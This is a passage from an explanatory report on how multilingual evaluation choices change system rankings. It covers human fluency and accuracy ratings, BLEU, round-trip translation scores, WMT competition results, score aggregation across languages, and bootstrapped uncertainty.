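The Russian order also depends on the separate group of raters who scored the data-to-text model. If they were 0.6 points more generous than the others, the model belongs in third place. Tau would then be 0.33 between Russian and French and 0.67 between Russian and Marathi, so the Russian ranking would be closer to the Marathi ranking than to the French one. A difference of 0.6 is large for two groups of raters, but 0.3 would be enough to move the model out of first place.

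### New situations, accuracy and BLEU

The order in Marathi also depends on the test sentences. Templates can't handle situations for which nobody has written one, so only the model and machine translation took part in the test on new situations:

| | French | Russian | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, data-to-text model | 4.58 | 4.35 | 3.50 |
| Fluency, machine translation | 4.43 | 3.70 | 4.15 |
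| Accuracy, data-to-text model | 78% | 50% | 41% |
| Accuracy, machine translation | 96% | 79% | 77% |

In Marathi, the model was more fluent than machine translation in familiar situations (4.05 vs. 3.73) but less fluent in new ones (3.50 vs. 4.15). In Russian, it was more fluent in both. The note about separate raters applies only to the familiar situations, so the model's lead in Russian is probably real.

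Machine translation ranks first for accuracy in all three languages. In Russian, raters rated the model's replies as more fluent but marked half of its outputs as inaccurate, so ranking the systems by fluency alone would still put the model first.

Back in the familiar situations, accuracy and BLEU order the four systems differently from fluency:

| System | Accuracy: French | Russian | Marathi | BLEU: French | Russian | Marathi |
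|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text model | 91% | 72% | 66% | 41 | 37 | 33 |
| Corrected templates | 91% | 79% | 82% | 47 | 44 | 51 |
| Plain templates | 88% | 79% | 83% | 46 | 41 | 51 |
| Machine translation | 90% | 71% | 72% | 39 | 15 | 15 |

BLEU ranks templates first, the model third and machine translation last in every language, so a tester who relied on it would conclude that testing in French alone was enough. But BLEU probably favours templates in this test, because each template is a human translation of the same sentence pattern as the reference and so shares much of the reference's wording.

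The accuracy ratings may partly measure inflection. Raters marked 21% of the Russian texts produced by plain templates as inaccurate, even though these templates copy every fact. Some raters may have treated a name in the wrong grammatical form as a wrong fact.

### Scarce text and inflection

Russian widened the gaps between systems without changing their order, while Marathi changed the order. The likely reasons are that Russian is inflected and that little Marathi text is available, though the scores support this only partly. The gap between the most and least fluent systems is 0.45 points in French, 1.14 in Russian and 0.59 in Marathi.

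Human translations serve as a baseline for comparing results across languages. In French, the model scored 0.01 above the human translations and the plain templates scored 0.32 below them. In Marathi, the model scored 0.45 below and the plain templates only 0.18 below. Relative to the templates, the model therefore did 0.60 points worse in Marathi than in French, with 0.46 of the difference due to the model's lower score against the baseline and 0.14 due to the templates' higher one.

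Scarce text is a good explanation for the larger part. The model learned from 451 examples in each language, so the shortage must be in the general text it had learned from earlier. The grammar corrector's results also support this explanation. It raised fluency by 0.17 points in French and 0.26 in Russian but had no effect in Marathi, which Chuklin and colleagues attribute to a weak corrector. Even in Russian it did not fix every error, perhaps because templates produce errors that people rarely make, such as a nominative where the sentence needs a dative.

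The smaller part may come from the choice of names. Many modern names in Marathi take a postposition without changing their stem, so a template with the postposition already in place gets them right. The names in the test came from the Hindi part of the corpus, which does not separate names that keep their stem in Marathi, like Mumbai, from names that change it, like Pune. With more names like Pune, the plain templates would probably lose some of their lead.

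At WebNLG, generating text in English and then translating it won in Irish, which has little text available, but lost in Russian, which has much more. These two languages alone can't show whether the amount of available text explains the reversal, and a similar reversal occurred between two languages that both have little text. In BhashaKritika, writing in English and translating gave worse grammar than direct writing in Marathi but mostly better grammar in Kannada.

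### Round-trip scores for 22 models

Four systems are too few to show how common such reversals are. Skorobogat and colleagues tested 22 model variants in 2026 with their chains of four languages. Three chains consist of languages with plenty of text, three include languages with a medium amount, and two include low-resource languages such as Hausa, Amharic, Quechua and Guarani. The scores are the percentage of texts that came back into English with their meaning largely intact, with ranks in brackets:

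| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 (1) | 94.7 (1) | 59.2 (1) |
| GLM-5 (Thinking) | 89.8 (2) | 80.0 (5) | 18.8 (5) |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Thinking) | 89.5 (3) | 82.0 (2) | 28.0 (3) |
| Gemma 4 31B (Instruct) | 89.0 (joint 4) | 81.3 (joint 3) | 32.0 (2) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 81.3 (9) | 57.7 (10) | 1.0 (joint 16) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (Thinking) | 76.3 (12) | 56.0 (12) | 7.2 (7) |
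| Nemotron 3 Nano | 11.2 (22) | 0.8 (22) | 3.0 (9) |

Gemini 3 Flash came first or joint first in all eight chains, whichever languages they used. The ranking of systems is almost the same on the high- and medium-resource chains (Spearman's rank correlation ρ = 0.99, calculated from the published scores). It changes more between the high- and low-resource chains, where ρ is 0.71.

GLM-5's fall from second to fifth is partly misleading. In the high-resource chains, six models scored between 87.3 and 89.8, and with 600 texts each, differences that small could easily be chance, so GLM-5 was not clearly better than Gemma 4. The low-resource chains revealed a 13-point difference between the two, which is well beyond chance.

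Nemotron's rise from last to ninth has the opposite cause, a floor effect. When a test is so hard that most systems fail almost everything, their order means little. Nemotron passed 12 of 400 texts (3.0%), the next two models passed 11 each, and the last-place model passed none. Without Nemotron, the correlation between the high- and low-resource chains rises from 0.71 to 0.79.

Some of Nemotron's 12 passes may not be translations. In the South American chain it scored 4.5, slightly above Gemma 4's score of 4.0. A weak model that leaves a text in Spanish when asked for Quechua can preserve its meaning better than one that attempts the translation. Nobody has checked whether this happened, but running a language detector on the intermediate texts would show it.

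Two systems can change places even between groups of languages at the same resource level. Gemma 4 beat Qwen3.5-397B (Thinking) 60.0 to 41.0 in the African chain but lost 4.0 to 15.0 in the South American one. Among the medium-resource chains, Gemma 4 led 90.0 to 77.0 in South Asia (Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Punjabi) and trailed 61.5 to 87.0 in Northern Europe (Icelandic, Swedish, Finnish and Lithuanian). For an assistant that has to write Marathi, the South Asian result is more relevant than either model's average.

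These chains test meaning and miss most wrong endings, so none of the rankings shows which model inflects words best. Google has since released newer Flash models, so the method of comparing resource levels will stay useful longer than the ranking itself.

### Human ratings from translation competitions

The yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the largest competitions in which people rate systems in many languages. The leading systems usually do well in most of these languages. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won in 9 of 11 language pairs (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2024). In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs, according to the translation company Lara Translate (*Gemini vs GPT for translation in 2026*, 2026).

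Differences between kinds of system can be even more stable. Dranch (2025) reports in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that large language models beat the dedicated translation engines, including DeepL, Yandex and Google Translate, in all of the 2025 tasks, so adding another language would probably not change the conclusion.

For 2026, WMT planned to have people rate all submitted systems instead of using automatic scores to drop the weak ones. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, analysed the published ratings, which cover 48 systems. Their own entry was a set of translations that a program had picked from the outputs of several models. They compared it with six strong systems on the same passages. These are some of the results for translation from English, on a scale from 0 to 100:

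| Target language | Score of the entry | Difference from the six systems (95% interval) | Share picked from open translation models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenian | 81.0 | −1.2 (−2.6 to +0.3) | 3% |
| Kazakh | 78.4 | −3.1 (−4.6 to −1.7) | 16% |
| Icelandic | 79.1 | −3.4 (−4.9 to −1.9) | 24% |
| Ukrainian | 78.9 | −5.7 (−7.4 to −4.2) | 44% |
| Belarusian | 67.5 | −9.0 (−11.4 to −6.8) | 17% |
| Russian | 72.4 | −9.2 (−11.2 to −7.5) | 48% |
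| German | 59.7 | −9.3 (−12.6 to −6.0) | 61% |

The entry nearly matched the strong systems in Armenian but was far behind in Russian, even though Russian has much more text available. This was mostly because of how the program picked its translations. For Armenian, it took almost all of them from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, partly because a language check had ruled out many other candidates. For Russian, it took nearly half from smaller open models, whose translations the raters scored much lower than the program's automatic metric did. Belarusian is an exception, because the entry was far behind there even though the program took few translations from the open models.

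A system's rank may change between languages because it uses a component in one language and not in another. Commercial products can also work this way, for instance if they send some languages to a cheaper model. A tester can ask the supplier whether they do this, or look for groups of languages with similar errors.

The scores in the column can't be compared with one another, because the language pairs had different mixtures of text and different raters. Comparing systems on the same passages removes much of this problem. German has the lowest score, but the deficit relative to other systems is about the same there as in Russian and Belarusian.

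An automatic ranking can be consistent across languages and still differ from human judgments. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) used its own metric to rank the 2026 systems in 21 language pairs. Machine translations that a person had corrected came first or second in every pair where they appeared. Translations that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of only 13.3, although human raters put them first.

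When competing systems score close together, the top system can change from one language to another. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* describes a system that translates between English and eleven Indian languages by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash with similar examples. This 2026 competition entry had the best BLEU score in 9 of 19 tasks and the best chrF++ score in 11, by small margins. It is probably the best system overall, but a test on only one or two of those languages could easily have ranked another system first.

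### Omnilingual MT

Sometimes the languages change the size of a lead more than its direction. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, present translation models from Meta for some 1,600 languages. In 57 translation directions, people compared a version of one model, OMT-LLaMA, with whichever rival had done best on automatic scores. The scale runs from 1 to 5, and at about 2.5 a system conveys the core meaning of most sentences:

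| Direction | Number tested | OMT-LLaMA ahead | OMT-LLaMA | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between languages with more text | 16 | 12 | 4.03 | 3.45 |
| From more text to less | 18 | 15 | 2.99 | 1.61 |
| From less text to more | 15 | 12 | 3.26 | 2.69 |
| Between languages with less text | 8 | 5 | 2.96 | 2.66 |

OMT-LLaMA won in 44 of the 57 directions and was never more than 0.3 points behind. Its lead was largest, 1.38 points, when the output language had little text available, and competing systems often produced nothing useful in those languages. If the test had included only well-resourced languages, OMT-LLaMA would still have won, but by less than half as much. Meta ran the comparison on its own model, although it made the test harder by choosing the strongest competing system for each direction.

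The ranking of Meta's two designs depends much more on which languages are tested. OMT-NLLB can write in about 250 languages, and it does better than OMT-LLaMA in many of those that have a fair amount of text. OMT-LLaMA can write in around 1,000. OMT-NLLB could well come first on a list of 50 major languages, but it would lose on a list of 500 because it can't write in half of them.

### Combining languages into one score

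A developer who can deploy only one system needs to combine the results for several languages, and the method can decide the winner. The fluency ratings from Chuklin and colleagues are enough to show this. The data-to-text model scored 4.64 in French, 4.51 in Russian and 4.05 in Marathi, and the corrected templates 4.48, 4.21 and 4.29:

| Method | Data-to-text model | Corrected templates | Winner |
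|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 4.40 | 4.33 | model |
| Mean weighted by native speakers | 4.42 | 4.30 | model |
| Mean weighted by users, 70% of them Marathi speakers | 4.21 | 4.31 | templates |
| Mean rank among the four systems (lower is better) | 1.67 | 2.00 | model |
| Score in the worst language | 4.05 | 4.21 | templates |

A weighted mean multiplies each score by the number of people who use the language, adds the results and divides by the total number of people. With about 80 million native speakers of French, 150 million of Russian and 83 million of Marathi, the model gets

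(80 × 4.64 + 150 × 4.51 + 83 × 4.05) / 313 = 4.42

Worldwide speaker numbers are rarely the right weights for a product. If 70% of an assistant's users are in Maharashtra and the rest are split equally between French and Russian speakers, the corrected templates rank higher. With the rest still split equally, the ranking reverses if the share of Marathi speakers falls below about 49%.

Mean rank counts a lead of 0.01 points the same as a lead of 1 point. It also depends on which other systems are in the comparison. Suppose two more systems entered, scoring 4.20 and 4.15 in Marathi and poorly elsewhere. The model would drop from third to fifth in Marathi, and its mean rank would worsen from 1.67 to 2.33. The corrected templates would stay at 2.00 and take the lead, although neither system's text would have changed.

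Ranking systems by their worst language suits a company that wants to guarantee a minimum quality in every language. But in this example, that means comparing the model's Marathi score with the templates' Russian score, and the two come from different raters. The model scores at most 0.45 points below the human translations in the same language, and the templates at most 0.41, so the templates' apparent advantage of 0.16 points shrinks to 0.04.

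Average scores can mislead when systems cover different languages. A system that covers only French and German will usually have a higher mean than one that also covers Marathi. A fair comparison uses only the languages that both systems cover, and lists separately the ones each system can't handle. If users will need those languages, being unable to generate them should count as a failure.

The same problem arises within a language, because the ranking can depend on how a tester averages over texts. Skorobogat and colleagues published two overall averages of the same results. The first weights eight kinds of text equally, so informal text counts for an eighth, and Qwen3.5-397B (Thinking) is second with 73.8, ahead of Gemma 4 (Instruct) with 73.0. The second weights every text equally, so informal text counts for a fifth, and Gemma is second with 71.9 and Qwen third with 71.3. The order changes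 because Qwen scores much lower than Gemma on informal text (45.0 against 56.9).

Kanojia and colleagues found a larger effect in the WMT ratings. Their entry ranked 13th of 44 systems when they averaged over passages and 20th over documents. Raters saw each speech transcript as a single passage, while a software document could have 37 passages, so speech made up 20% of the entry's passages but 66% of its documents. The same change in averaging moved human post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine translation, from eighth to second.

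For a restaurant assistant, a reply is the natural unit, since users read one reply at a time. The tester should choose the unit and the weights before seeing the scores, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the average that favours a preferred system.

### Uncertainty in a ranking

Two equally good systems will swap places from one language to the next by chance alone. If each independently has an even chance of scoring higher in any language, the probability that the same system scores higher in all eight languages in a test is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or less than 1%. A change in ranking between languages is therefore not enough to show that the choice of languages affects which system is better.

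To show that two languages differ in how they separate the systems, a tester has to compare the gap between the systems in each language. Chuklin and colleagues' model led the plain templates by 0.33 points in French and trailed them by 0.27 in Marathi, a change of 0.60. If each gap has a standard error of 0.08 (an invented figure), the standard error of the change is √(0.08² + 0.08²) = 0.11, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.82. That would be clear evidence that the gap differs between the two languages.

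For a whole ranking, bootstrapping is more practical. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the test inputs, allowing repeats, then recalculates every system's score and rank. It does this a thousand times or more. Kanojia and colleagues' entry ranked between 11th and 15th in 95% of such samples, and this range is more informative than the single rank of 13th. Each sample should use the same inputs for all systems, so that a difficult name affects them all. If several raters judged one output, their ratings should be sampled together.

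Bootstrapping the inputs doesn't measure how the results would vary in languages outside the test. The model's lead over the corrected templates was 0.16 points in French, 0.30 in Russian and −0.24 in Marathi, an average of 0.07. Treating the three languages as a random sample of all languages gives a 95% interval from about −0.6 to +0.8, so the results can't show which system would be better in a fourth language. Narrowing this interval would require testing more languages, since adding inputs in the same three would hardly change it.

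A developer who will release a product only in French, Russian and Marathi doesn't need that wider interval, because no other languages matter for the product. A separate result for each language is more useful, such as "in Marathi, the templates lead by 0.24 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 0.4" (the interval is invented). If the interval is entirely above zero in one language and entirely below zero in another, the developer can consider using different systems for different languages.
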